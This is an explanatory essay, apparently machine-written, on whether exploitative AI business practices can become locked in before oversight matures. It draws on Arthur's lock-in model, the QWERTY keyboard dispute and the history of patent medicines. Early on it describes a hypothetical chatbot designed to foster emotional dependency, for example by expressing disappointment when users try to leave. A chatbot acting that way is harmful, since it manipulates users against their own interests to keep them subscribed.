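# Can exploitative uses of AI become locked in before oversight matures?

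## What lock-in means and how increasing returns produce it

Lock-in is the persistence of a practice after people have learned of a better alternative, because switching is more difficult or expensive than any one party will accept. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s to explain why some technologies keep a market long after engineers have improved on them. The same reasoning may apply to exploitative business practices, which profit from deceiving people or from taking money, data or attention that people would not knowingly give. AI gives companies new ways to do both, while the lawmakers, agencies, courts and outside auditors who provide oversight, by finding such practices and stopping them, are still learning what to look for. The question is whether some of these practices can become so established in the meantime that removing them later is too difficult or expensive.

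A company that sells chatbot subscriptions might notice that customers who feel attached to the chatbot seldom cancel. It might then deepen that attachment, for example by having the chatbot express disappointment whenever a user tries to end a conversation. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, points out that developers can engineer chatbots to foster emotional dependency and have an incentive to maximise usage whether or not it benefits the user. If researchers needed five years to establish that the design harms people, by then the company's income would depend on it, rivals would have copied it, and many users would feel its removal as a loss.

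### Popular, entrenched or permanent

People use the word "lock-in" for at least three situations, which call for different responses. The mildest is mere popularity, where many firms follow a practice because it is profitable and would drop it quickly if a new law made it unprofitable. Old equipment can make a popular practice look more locked in than it is. A firm keeps an obsolete machine because it has already paid for it, but this effect ends when the machine wears out. In an encyclopedia entry, the economic historian Douglas Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence (the dependence of an outcome on the order of earlier events as well as on present costs and preferences).

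The most common railway gauge came from coal tramways near Newcastle, where the engineer George Stephenson had worked with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. He used the same width for the first modern railways without asking whether it was the best one. Engineers have mostly favoured a broader gauge, but over half of the world's railway routes use Stephenson's, even though none of the original gauge-specific equipment is still in service. Puffert explains that track and wheels wear out at different times, so each replacement has to fit whatever remains, and that a railway benefits from matching its neighbours. A country can change its gauge, but doing so is very expensive and requires many parties to act together. This is the sense of lock-in that matters for commercial AI, in which removing a practice is possible but remains difficult for decades.

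Writers on the long-term future use "lock-in" to mean something far more extreme. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, published *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay about effects that would last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole future. In one scenario, a dominant world power trains an AI system to enforce a constitution, stores copies in several places, and periodically reloads the original to check that later versions have not drifted. The tricks that keep people subscribed to a chatbot have far less lasting effects, and nothing in the economics of lock-in supports a claim of permanence on that scale.

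The essay uses the term "persistent path-dependence" because "lock-in" suggests that nobody can leave, whereas a ruler may be able to change course but never want to. The same can be true of a firm. If it could drop a deceptive design tomorrow at little cost and keeps it only because the design makes money, an enforced ban would end the practice. The harder cases are those where changing course would be expensive even if the firm or regulator wanted to do it.

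### Arthur's model

Lock-in of the railway kind depends on increasing returns to adoption: the more people use an option, the more the next person benefits from choosing it. One source of these returns is experience, because engineers improve a design as they watch people use it. Another is the network effect, which makes a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, distinguishes direct network effects, as with telephones, from indirect ones, as when a popular computer attracts more software and becomes a better purchase even for people who will never meet its other owners.

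In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur worked out how increasing returns affect a market. He begins with an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and no rule says which side to drive on. At first the choices are mixed. Then one side gets ahead by chance, perhaps because a dog runs into the road, the remaining drivers follow the majority, and soon everyone drives on that side. No one could have predicted which side from the drivers' preferences.

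His formal version has two kinds of adopter, R-agents and S-agents, who arrive one at a time in random order, with even odds at each arrival. Each must choose technology A or technology B on the spot and then keeps it. An agent's payoff is a fixed personal liking plus a bonus for every earlier adopter of the same technology:

| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R-agent | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
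| S-agent | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of agents who have already chosen A and B, while r and s are the sizes of the bonus for R-agents and S-agents. R-agents start out preferring A, so a_R is larger than b_R. S-agents start out preferring B, so b_S is larger than a_S. The agents could also be app makers choosing between two ways of earning money, where each firm that chooses one way makes trained staff, software tools and business partners easier for the next firm to find.

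From here on, only A's lead, d = n_A − n_B, matters. While the lead is small, all agents follow their own taste, so d rises by one when an R-agent arrives and falls by one when an S-agent arrives. If the two types are equally likely to arrive, d follows a random walk, like a gambler's winnings on a series of coin tosses. But if A gets far enough ahead, the benefit of its larger crowd outweighs an S-agent's preference for B, and S-agents start choosing A too. This switch comes at d = (b_S − a_S)/s, where an S-agent's two payoffs are equal. In the other direction, R-agents switch to B at d = −(a_R − b_R)/r. Mathematicians call these points absorbing barriers because a walk that reaches one never returns. Past either barrier, both types choose the leader, and each choice adds to the lead and makes the leader more attractive to the next agent.

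Suppose that a_R = 10, b_R = 7, a_S = 8, b_S = 10 and r = s = 0.5, and that an indifferent agent chooses the leader. S-agents prefer B by 2 points, and each unit of A's lead reduces that preference by half a point, so A locks in at a lead of 4. R-agents prefer A by 3 points, so B locks in at a lead of 6. If the first four arrivals are all R-agents, which has a one-in-sixteen chance, A locks in before any S-agent arrives.

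A's chance of winning follows from the distances to the two barriers. If h(d) is that chance when A's lead is d, then h(d) must be the average of h(d + 1) and h(d − 1), because the next adopter is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one. The graph of h is therefore a straight line. It rises from 0 at d = −6, where B has won, to 1 at d = 4, where A has won, which is 0.1 per step. The market opens at d = 0, six steps above the bottom, so A's chance is 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6. By a standard result about random walks, the average time to reach a barrier is the product of the two distances, here 4 × 6 = 24 adoptions. In a market of millions, few people would notice the contest before it ended.

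In this example, a world that uses only A is slightly better than one that uses only B, because the fixed likings of one R-agent and one S-agent add up to 18 under A and 17 under B. The figure of 0.6 does not result from that advantage, and B still takes the whole market four times in ten.

When returns diminish with adoption, each adoption makes a technology less attractive to the next adopter, as when hydroelectric power runs short of good dam sites. Agents then shift away from whichever option is ahead, and the barriers push the walk back toward the middle. In Arthur's symmetric case, the market tends to an even split regardless of the order in which agents arrive, so early accidents have no lasting effect.

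Increasing returns also make subsidies, the usual remedy, less effective. Once A leads by 4 or more, an S-agent who chose B would give up 0.5d − 2 points, and a subsidy has to cover at least that. A very small subsidy is enough at a lead of 4, but the loss to cover is 3 points at a lead of 10, 8 at 20, and 48 at 100. Every newcomer now picks A, which adds one to the lead and half a point to the subsidy needed to win back the next S-agent. Arthur concludes that marginal subsidies and taxes are ineffective after lock-in. He also warns that a subsidy large enough to work can swing the whole market to B and drive A out, so a government that wants to keep both options alive is balancing on what he calls a razor-edge.

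### A market that settles on the worse technology

In the example with two kinds of agent, either result suits some of them. Arthur also shows that identical, rational adopters can end up with a technology that gives them a lower total payoff than the alternative would have, even without chance events. Suppose that A gives each adopter a payoff of 10 + 0.1n and B gives 8 + 0.5n, where n is the number of people who have already chosen that technology. The first adopter compares 10 with 8 and chooses A. This raises A's payoff to 10.1 for the second adopter, while B's stays at 8, so the second and every later adopter also choose A. After 100 adoptions, A gives the next person a payoff of 20, whereas B would have given 58 if those 100 people had chosen it.

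Each person in the chain made the best choice for themselves. B's payoff would have matched A's once each had five adopters and exceeded it after that, but the first people to choose B would have had to accept a small loss. Adding 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 points to the payoffs of the first four adopters, about 5 points in total, would have drawn them to B. B would then have matched A's opening payoff of 10 and needed no more help. After 100 people have chosen A, moving newcomers to B would require covering a gap of 12 points for the first, 11.5 for the second, and so on through two dozen adopters, for a total of about 150 points, or thirty times as many as at the start.

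Arthur advises a government with a clear favourite among competing technologies to tilt the process towards it at the outset, because under increasing returns the result can be influenced only at certain moments. He acknowledges that a government may not know which infant technology will turn out well, and that underwriting many of them costs money.

The real cases he considers likely fit the arithmetic less neatly. He thinks the most common pattern is that people adopt a technology for sound reasons, and conditions change after users and supporting equipment have adapted to it. He cites the programming language FORTRAN as an example. Exploitative practices could follow this pattern without anyone planning it, if a company adopts a design when there is no rule or evidence against it and builds everything else around it before the evidence arrives.

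Other economists were slow to take up the argument. Arthur says in *Increasing Returns* that four leading journals rejected the paper over six years. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), became one of the most cited papers in the field.

### Where businesses depart from the model

Arthur assumes that his technologies are open to everyone and that nobody manipulates the competition between them. He notes in a footnote that patents and trade secrets break this assumption. It rarely holds in business, because companies own and promote their products.

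Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis based the main objection to Arthur on this gap. As Puffert reports their argument, an owner with foresight can prevent the bad result by selling B below cost to early adopters, then recovering the money once wider adoption has made B worth more. In the example, an owner could spend 5 points and later charge for a technology worth 58. Liebowitz and Margolis add that if an inferior outcome survives anyway, it is probably because fixing it would cost more than it would gain, in which case it is not really inefficient.

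This argument has considerable force where a superior product has an owner, but it applies less well to exploitation, for two reasons. First, the exploitative system often has an owner while the better alternative does not. A company can own a system that exploits its users and collect the proceeds, but it is hard to own the absence of deception, and a firm that pays to educate the public about a hidden cost also helps its honest rivals. Klemperer finds that a proprietary technology, whose single owner can market it strategically, tends to beat an open alternative that no one sponsors. Second, Liebowitz and Margolis ask whether total gains exceed total costs, and Puffert objects that their scheme leaves out how rewards are divided between winners and losers. The complaint against an exploitative practice is that the seller keeps the gains while the users bear the losses. Removing such a practice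 can therefore be expensive for the people who profit from it and still be well worth doing.

Arthur's 1989 paper concludes that rational expectations about what later adopters will choose can also strengthen lock-in, since people who expect A to win have one more reason to choose it now.

Even more important here, Arthur's model assumes that agents know exactly what payoff each technology will give them when they choose. Deception falsifies that knowledge. If a practice's true payoff is 6, its seller can attract adopters by making it look like 10, and the feedback then acts on the false payoff. In some markets, such as the trade in patent medicines, every seller hides a cost and none gains by revealing it, which is called a deceptive equilibrium. Arthur's result is therefore conservative in one respect, because it shows that people can lock themselves into something bad even when no one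 lies to them.

His adopters also never change their minds, whereas real customers can leave if they accept the switching cost, which is whatever a user or firm loses in time, money, data or habit by changing to an alternative. Klemperer's examples include closing a bank account, learning a new software package and giving up frequent-flyer points. Switching costs encourage a pricing pattern he calls "bargain-then-ripoff", in which a seller offers low prices to attract customers and charges high prices once they are stuck, as with a printer sold below cost and the expensive ink that fits it. In the simplest models, the early bargain exactly makes up for the later overcharge. Klemperer concludes from the wider literature that things do not usually work out so well, though he concedes that convincing empirical evidence is scarce. When a seller exploits customers' data or attention, the early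 bargain seems to make up for even less of the later harm, because customers who do not know about that harm cannot negotiate compensation in advance.

Switching costs and network effects lock people in differently. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, observe that switching costs give a seller power over the same buyer who made the earlier purchase, while network effects give it power over other buyers. A person can be stuck with a service because it holds years of their records or because their friends or suppliers all use it, and either reason is enough on its own. A regulator that made records portable could ease the first problem without affecting the second.

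Some departures from Arthur's assumptions weaken lock-in. In his model, the benefit of adopting a technology grows with each additional adopter, without limit. If the gains level off, as they might once engineers have learned most of what there is to learn, a lead of a million adopters may be worth no more than a lead of a thousand, and both technologies can survive. An honest competitor with a modest following would then be able to stay in the market, and customers would have an alternative. Whether returns level off has to be determined separately for each market.

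Hila's 2026 paper adapts Arthur's equation to people who delegate their work to AI. The payoff from delegating becomes U_A = P_A(n_A)/C_A + r·n_A, where n_A is the number of people who delegate, P_A is the quality of the results, C_A is the effort the process takes, and r·n_A is Arthur's bonus for doing what others do. The new element is that quality depends on adoption. It may improve at first, but past some threshold it falls, because unchecked errors accumulate and people lose the skill to spot them. One more user changes the payoff by r + ΔP_A/C_A, where ΔP_A is the resulting change in quality. If r is 0.5, C_A is 2 and each new user lowers quality by 0.4, the payoff still rises by 0.3, so delegating becomes more attractive to the next person even as the work gets worse.

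Hila calls the result delegation lock-in. Once most others have stopped checking, careful users give it up too because it slows them down. The paper is purely theoretical, and Hila does not measure where the threshold lies or whether any profession has crossed it. Hila also describes two other stable outcomes. In one, a minority keeps verifying, and in the other, institutions impose standards for showing where work came from. The formula is still useful for thinking about exploitation because it does not assume, as Arthur does, that a popular option gets better with use.

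### Collingridge's dilemma

Early action takes far fewer resources, but David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in 1980 why it is hard to justify. When a technology is new and society could still control it, nobody knows enough about its harms to make the case for control. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his further point that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

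Arthur's market of identical adopters shows both halves of the dilemma. Correcting the market takes 5 points at the start and 150 after 100 adoptions. But at the start, people can see only that A's payoff is 10 and B's is 8. They would have to use B to learn that it improves five times as fast, and they have no reason to use it.

According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge thought decision-makers could still control technology if they kept several options open, preferred technologies whose mistakes people can correct, and managed entrenchment as it develops. He thought a system of many small units was easier to change than one with a few very large units that depend on specialised infrastructure. These strategies do not require decision-makers to forecast the harm accurately.

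*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, argues that recent decades refute the most extreme form of the dilemma. Regulators in industrial democracies have repeatedly reduced harms they had allowed to spread, even when an industry had a stake in continuing. Estimated yearly deaths in the United States from respiratory illness caused by coal-fired power fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. The article attributes many such successes to the familiarity of the mechanisms involved. For example, even when an engine or factory is new, scientists already understand what its smoke contains and where it goes.

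Exploitative AI has less of that advantage. The article lists three kinds of risk that societies have managed badly: those with newly identified causes, those that depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation, and those that come from broad, loosely defined capabilities. A chatbot that cultivates dependence fits at least the last two, because the harm depends on how the user responds and the same system that flatters one person helps another with homework. That is a reason to expect slower detection than with air pollution, but it does not show that control will fail once the harm is detected.

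### How to tell whether a practice is locked in

Four questions separate lock-in from ordinary profitability in a particular case.

- **Did anyone know of a better alternative?** If nobody did, the practice may have lasted for want of ideas. Hindsight is a hazard here, because an option that looks obvious today may not have been available to the people who made the choice.
- **What raised the cost of leaving?** The answer could be a network effect, a switching cost, equipment that only works with the old method, or an industry with the money to resist. If the answer is only that the practice was lucrative, then the firm could have left and chose not to.
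- **Who could measure the harm?** Outsiders need a detection tool, meaning any method that lets them show that a practice is happening or doing damage, such as a chemical assay, an audit or a benchmark. Matters stand very differently when the seller alone holds the instruments or the data.
- **What ended the practice, if anything did?** A statute, a lawsuit, a rival product and a new measurement are different kinds of ending. Each suggests a different view of what had been holding the practice in place.

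A sound study of whether exploitative practices tend to lock in needs to compare practices that ended with practices that lasted. Researchers will naturally think of famous survivors first, but studying only survivors cannot show how often practices last, and it can also mislead researchers about causes. Suppose twenty exploitative practices all have strong network effects, and regulators remove fifteen of them. A historian who studies only the remaining five will find network effects in every one and may conclude that network effects make a practice irremovable, even though regulators removed three-quarters of the practices that had them. The comparison also benefits from a contested case such as the QWERTY keyboard, where economists still argue over whether the survivor was inferior in the first place.

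Even then, one bias remains, because historians can only compare practices that somebody detected. The comparison omits deceptions that no outsider ever measured, and these may be the most durable kind.

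## The QWERTY keyboard: a famous example under dispute

Economists have used the QWERTY keyboard as the standard example of lock-in since 1985, and other economists have argued for almost as long that the example is false. The keyboard's layout doesn't exploit anyone, but the dispute is relevant here because it shows how much evidence a claim of lock-in needs.

### David's account

The economic historian Paul David made the keyboard famous among economists with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The paper begins with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who built an early typewriter. Each key swung a metal typebar up to the paper, and bars struck in quick succession tended to clash and jam. Sholes spent years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to reduce the clashes, and the arms maker Remington took over production in 1873. Sales were poor at first. At the start of the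 1880s there were not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival makers were bringing out designs without typebars, which avoided the jamming problem. Some came with the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row (where the fingers rest) held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words.

David thinks touch typing decided the contest between keyboard layouts in the late 1880s, because its first teachers built the method around Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Offices wanted machines that the available typists could use, and students wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, so more QWERTY typists led to more QWERTY machines, and vice versa. This is the feedback in Arthur's model. Meanwhile, building a typewriter with any layout was becoming cheap, but retraining a typist was still expensive. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars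 gave in and offered QWERTY as an option.

In the 1930s August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented a new keyboard layout with W. L. Dealey. TIME reported his finding that typists made 32 percent of their strokes on the home row of the standard keyboard, against 70 percent on his. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that the extra speed would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. He argues that employers still had little reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take the new skill to another firm. He concludes that competition drove the industry to standardise too early on "the wrong system".

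### The typing trials

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. They retold the story for general readers in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), including their long search for the Navy study. They finally got a copy from a group called Dvorak International, after the Library of Congress and the National Archives could not produce one. They suspect that few of the scholars who cited the study had read it.

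In the Navy trial, 14 typists who averaged a slow 32 words a minute practised on newly overhauled Dvorak machines for two hours a day. After 83 hours they averaged 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 percent. Another 18 typists, who started at 29 words a minute, practised on QWERTY and improved by 28 percent.

However, the experimenters measured the two groups differently. For the Dvorak group, they compared the first test with the last. For the QWERTY group, they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, because three typists had begun with net scores of zero. When typists are improving, averaging raises their starting speed and lowers their finishing speed, which understates their gain. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the starting tests alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Correcting for this would still leave the Dvorak group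 ahead, but by a smaller margin. The report lacks the figures needed to correct the finishing speed. It also omits how the experimenters chose the typists and whether the QWERTY group had overhauled machines too.

Dvorak was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies during the war, and Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, later reported that Dvorak had conducted the experiment. Dvorak owned the patent on his keyboard and had already received at least $130,000 from the Carnegie Commission for Education for his research on it. This doesn't prove the result wrong, but it does mean that the most dramatic evidence against QWERTY came from someone who stood to profit from replacing it.

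Strong ran the main test that went against Dvorak, which the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, published in 1956. Ten government typists retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to get back to their old speeds. Strong then gave them further training alongside ten equally skilled typists who practised on QWERTY. The QWERTY group improved faster, and he advised the government not to switch. The sample was small, and critics have accused Strong of favouring the QWERTY group. But his test included a group practising on QWERTY, which most other trials lacked. That comparison matters because experienced typists also speed up on their old keyboard with more practice.

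| Trial | Result on Dvorak | QWERTY typists given extra practice |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 75 percent faster after 83 hours | 28 percent faster, by a different measure |
| General Services Administration, 1956 | Old speed regained after well over 100 hours | Improved faster than the Dvorak group |
| Western Electric, 1973 | 2.6 percent faster after 104 hours | None |
| Oregon State University, 1978 | 97.6 percent of old speed after 100 hours | None |

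In each of the last three trials, experienced typists needed roughly 100 hours to regain their old speed. Typists in the Navy trial did so in 52 hours, according to Dvorak's account as related in *The Dvorak Keyboard*.

Estimates of the final advantage also vary. The economist Neil Kay discusses the ergonomic research in Kay (2011), *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*. The three studies that Liebowitz and Margolis had cited found average speeds 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent higher on Dvorak. Yamada reviewed the research in 1980 and estimated an advantage of 15 to 20 percent on short copying tests. The advantage is hard to measure partly because almost every possible test subject has already used QWERTY. Anson, Simpson and colleagues tried to remove this head start by inverting the layouts in a study of one-handed typing, and the people using Dvorak's one-handed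 layouts were faster from the beginning. However, that result is weak evidence about ordinary two-handed typing. On balance, a small advantage for Dvorak seems plausible, but not one anywhere near 75 percent.

Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute that QWERTY's early rivals never had a fair chance. Typing contests were common in the late 1880s, and other machines did well in them. In February 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout, and his companion George McBride typed 129 blindfolded. So touch typing was not confined to QWERTY, even in its first years. Contests between champions are poor evidence about which layout suits an ordinary clerk, but they weaken the part of David's account in which only QWERTY benefited from touch typing.

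### Three degrees of path dependence

Even if Dvorak is a few percent faster, it does not follow that the market failed. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, divide cases in which an early choice persists into three degrees:

- **First degree:** the choice persists and does no harm. Someone who parts their hair on the left on a whim may do so for life, and lose nothing by it.
- **Second degree:** people choose sensibly with the knowledge they have, learn later that another option would have been better, and find it costly to change. They have reason for regret, but they could not have known.
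- **Third degree:** a better outcome was available at an acceptable cost, people could have recognised it, and they still did not get it.

They count only this avoidable kind of error as a market failure. In the other cases, nobody could have improved on the result, given what people knew and what a change would have cost. They adopt the economist Oliver Williamson's remediability test, which requires a critic to identify a specific remedy whose benefits exceed all its costs, including administration. The ten-day payback would have put QWERTY in the third degree, but without that figure the keyboard may be a case of regret at most.

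The cost in this test is the total cost to everyone, which can be very different from the cost to one party acting alone. An office that switched to Dvorak by itself would have had trouble hiring typists, but not if all the others had switched with it. A regulator can do the most good in such cases.

The second degree fits exploitative practices badly, because it applies when people could not have known better. If a seller knew about a harm and concealed it, the buyers' ignorance was avoidable. Liebowitz and Margolis limit their optimism to markets where people can bargain voluntarily. Where coercion is possible, as under slavery or despotic government, they accept that bad arrangements might last a long time. A customer who agreed to something based on false information has not made the kind of bargain their argument relies on either, even though deception is not coercion.

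### Was the layout an accident?

Kay was mainly interested in the origin of the layout. Sholes's machine had 44 typebars hanging in a ring, and neighbouring bars were the most likely to jam. Characters from the top two rows of keys alternated around one half of the ring, and characters from the bottom two rows around the other half. Since the top row held numbers, the letters in the row below it, including E, R and T, nearly always had a number or punctuation mark on either side. Most of the letters that had to sit next to other letters came from the bottom two rows.

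Kay searched an electronic copy of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, about 145,000 words long, for consecutive letters whose typebars were next to each other. The 1873 QWERTY machine had 146 cases, or about one every thousand words. Half of them were in proper names or in forms of "neighbor" and "enjoy". An alphabetical keyboard on the same machine would have had 5,599, about one every 26 words. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports that a later run of the test found 2,358 for Dvorak's layout. Kay counted neighbouring letters, not actual jams, but a sixteenfold difference between QWERTY and Dvorak is hard to dismiss.

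According to a traditional story, Sholes worked from a list of common letter pairs and separated the letters in each pair. Kay shows that such a list would hardly have helped. If the type bars are placed at random, any given pair has a 2 in 43 chance of ending up side by side, so the chance that a dozen common pairs all stay apart is about (41/43)¹², slightly better than even. The QWERTY layout puts letters that rarely occur together side by side, which is more useful. For example, A has only Q beside it.

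Galbraith and Kay also went through about 600 letters, patent applications and other papers left by James Densmore, Sholes's partner and financial backer, and found only a few minor references to the keyboard. They interpret this as a sign that the partners were guarding a trade secret. A patent issued to Sholes in 1878 includes a drawing of the layout but does not claim it, and Galbraith and Kay reason that a claim would have forced him to publish the principle behind it.

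This is possible, but the partners would also have written little about the keyboard if they had thought it unimportant. In a November 1872 letter about getting used to the new layout, Densmore wrote that the change made "little or no difference", although he thought it better for all the machines to be alike. The Twain count is much stronger evidence of deliberate design than the archive.

Neither kind of evidence refutes the claim that QWERTY became inferior later. By about 1900 manufacturers were moving to typewriters that let the typist see the page, and the spacing of letters around Sholes's ring no longer mattered much. Galbraith and Kay themselves estimate that his principle was useful for about 25 years. QWERTY could therefore have been excellent in 1873 and a poor choice in 1936, which would match the pattern Arthur thought most common. In 2011 Kay interpreted his results as supporting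 David and Arthur, and described QWERTY as a nearly optimal solution to a serious but temporary problem.

David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, had also allowed for a designer with good reasons. The paper explains that a "historical accident" can be rational and even predictable, as long as its causes are unrelated to the consequences that matter later. Preventing jams seems to qualify, because nobody has used the machine in question for a century.

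By 2025 Kay had changed his mind about what the history shows, and he and Galbraith deny that QWERTY is a case of path dependence. Typists tend to be faster when successive letters fall to different hands, so they checked the ten most common letter pairs and the five most common triples in English. QWERTY alternates hands on six of the pairs and four of the triples, and it came out ahead of Dvorak and several other layouts, though fifteen combinations are a small sample for judging a keyboard. They also argue that hardly anyone changes their computer's layout, even though anyone can now do so with free software. But a typist who switches still has to retrain, and David thought the cost of retraining held QWERTY in place.

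### Platform competition in the laboratory

The keyboard market ran only once, but experimenters can run a market many times. They can also decide which option is better, which removes the dispute over whether the dominant one is inferior. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan had 80 people choose between two competing platforms in groups of four, over sets of 15 periods. According to HKUST, the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, one platform, usually the worse one, had a monopoly for the first third of the market's life. Then the competitor opened and everyone was free to switch.

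Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* quotes the experimenters, Hossain and Morgan, who found that no group got stuck on the inferior platform in sixty runs. A higher access fee slowed the better platform, but that platform still had 90 percent of the market after four periods. Hossain and Morgan concluded that lock-in is more a concern of theorists than a danger in real markets.

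Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform selection in the lab*, repeated the experiment and got the same result. They then raised some of the payoffs that players receive when the group is split between platforms, and coordination failed, even though the change did not affect anyone's best reply to the others' choices or the lowest payoff that players could guarantee themselves.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose two of four people have moved to the better platform. A third would get 6 points for joining them and 3 for staying behind with the fourth. If the experimenter raises the 3 to 5, moving is still the right choice, and the group can still settle only when everyone is on the same platform. But someone who hesitates now loses 1 point instead of 3, so people feel less pressure to move.

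Heggedal and Helland also found that, contrary to the earlier experiment, groups did worse when the inferior platform began with a monopoly. Standard theories of how groups settle on one equilibrium could not explain the players' behaviour, which looked like imperfect learning from experience. In a working-paper version, *Ongoing quest for QWERTY* (2012), they had already rejected the argument that such a theory is unnecessary because experimental markets perform well.

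Together, the two experiments show that a head start does not guarantee lock-in and that small details of the incentives can determine whether it happens. Both are weak guides to deceptive markets because the groups were tiny, nobody had to spend 100 hours retraining, and no seller tried to disguise the worse platform as the better one.

### Who has to prove what

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that if Dvorak were as good as the Navy claimed, large employers would have switched long ago, since retraining would have repaid its cost about 23 times in the first year. David objects that this kind of reasoning is circular, because it amounts to saying that markets cannot fail since somebody would have profited from fixing the failure. He is right about the general argument, but Liebowitz and Margolis have the better case against the Navy figure, because an employer who recovers the whole cost of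 retraining in ten days has little to fear from typists leaving for another firm.

The smaller the speed advantage, the longer a typist needs to recover the time spent retraining. Suppose retraining takes 100 hours, during which the typist produces nothing useful. At a gain of 75 percent, the typist makes up the loss in 133 hours of typing. At 5 percent it takes 2,000 hours, or four years for someone who types two hours each working day, and at 2.3 percent it takes more than 4,300. An employer could reasonably refuse to pay for retraining with so small a gain, but a young person with decades of typing ahead might still benefit. Kay points out that an advantage of even a few percent should normally be enough to win in a competitive market, so QWERTY's survival at that margin would suggest a barrier to switching. If Strong's trial was right, typists gain more from further practice on QWERTY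 than from retraining, and keeping it causes no loss. Choosing between these conclusions requires a trustworthy measurement of the two keyboards.

David thinks people who believe that QWERTY is as good as any alternative should have to prove it, because economic theory gives no reason to expect the best option to win once each adoption encourages more. But even if there is no reason to presume that the market chose well, that doesn't show it chose badly, and a government that wants to force a change needs positive evidence of harm. David is more persuasive about how to count the costs. Looking only at today's keyboards leaves out whatever typists lost during the decades of manual machines, and the costs of a bad standard also include the money people spend working around it.

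A claim of lock-in therefore needs someone with no stake in the answer to measure how much worse the established option is. It also needs an estimate of what switching would cost, for one party alone and for everyone together. In the keyboard dispute, the interested party was the challenger, who overstated the benefits of change. With exploitative practices, it is more often the established seller, who has an incentive to exaggerate the cost of stopping.

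## Patent medicines in the United States: deception before chemical testing

The harm done by patent medicines is much easier to establish than any harm from the QWERTY keyboard. These were ready-made remedies sold without a prescription. Their makers kept the ingredients secret and claimed cures for almost every illness. Despite the name, most makers chose not to patent their formulas, because a patent would have revealed them. They protected the bottle's shape and the label instead. Yearly sales in the United States rose from $3.5 million in 1859 to $74.5 million in 1904, according to the University of Toledo Libraries' *Patent Medicine*.

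### What the bottles contained

In *The Great American Fraud*, a series for Collier's Weekly, the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams (1905) estimated that Americans would spend about $75 million on patent medicines that year. A companion article in the collection treats that figure as the wholesale value and puts retail sales at about $100 million.

Peruna, the best-known brand, was roughly one part nearly pure alcohol to three parts water, and its seven drugs made up less than half of one percent. A bottle cost 15 to 18 cents to produce and sold for a dollar. Hostetter's Bitters contained 44 percent alcohol, and Lydia Pinkham's compound, which its makers advertised to women, contained 20 percent. Some catarrh powders contained cocaine, and some soothing syrups for babies contained opium. Adams retells a case from a medical journal in which a doctor diagnosed chronic alcoholism in a clergyman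 who had never knowingly drunk alcohol. The clergyman had been taking Peruna for months because he felt tired.

Peruna's makers claimed it cured only catarrh, but their booklet classed pneumonia, appendicitis and heart disease as forms of catarrh. The owner, S. B. Hartman, told Adams that no drug cures disease, except possibly quinine for malaria. He said patients got better because they believed in Peruna and found it gently stimulating. Another product, Liquozone, was about 99 percent water with a little sulphuric and sulphurous acid. Its makers claimed it would cure 37 kinds of illness, including cancer.

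Buyers had some reason to believe such claims, because most sick people recover no matter what they take. Makers printed grateful letters from customers who recovered, so readers did not hear from those who died. Makers could also buy testimonials from brokers, one of whom offered a senator's for $75 and a congressman's for $40.

Alcohol and opiates also gave customers a reason to come back. One veteran of the trade said a medicine should be full of dope, "so the more they take of it the more they'll want". Withdrawal made it harder for dependent customers to switch to a product without these drugs.

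### Red clauses

Doctors had distrusted the trade for decades, and a New York medical society set up a committee to study quack medicines as early as 1827. By 1905 public health officials were promoting labelling bills in about twenty states each year, but for twenty years the bills had almost always failed, largely because newspapers depended on the makers' advertising. The companion article in Adams's collection says newspapers earned $40 million a year from these advertisements. Several years earlier, Frank Cheney, who made Hall's Catarrh Cure, had put the figure at $20 million, counting only the larger firms.

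Cheney used this money to fight legislation. He told the Proprietary Association, the makers' trade body, that he had signed contracts with 15,000 to 16,000 newspapers. A clause in red type made each contract void if the state or federal government passed a law restricting the sale of proprietary medicines. When legislators in Illinois wanted to charge him $300, he wrote to about forty newspapers and asked them to look at their contracts. By his account, every one ran an article the following week.

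Other large firms adopted the red clause. Some added a second clause that let them cancel if a newspaper printed anything "detrimental" to their interests, in news or advertising. The Cleveland Press lost more than $18,000 of advertising after it ran articles about the medicine trade, and six makers cancelled within 48 hours. Its owner then promised that his newspapers would print no more such articles.

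In February 1905 Cheney wrote to newspapers across Massachusetts. He named five bills that would force him to stop advertising there and referred the papers to their contracts. The next month, members of the state's lower house debated a labelling bill for an afternoon and passed round a bottle of Peruna to taste. Only one newspaper in the state, the Springfield Republican, reported the debate.

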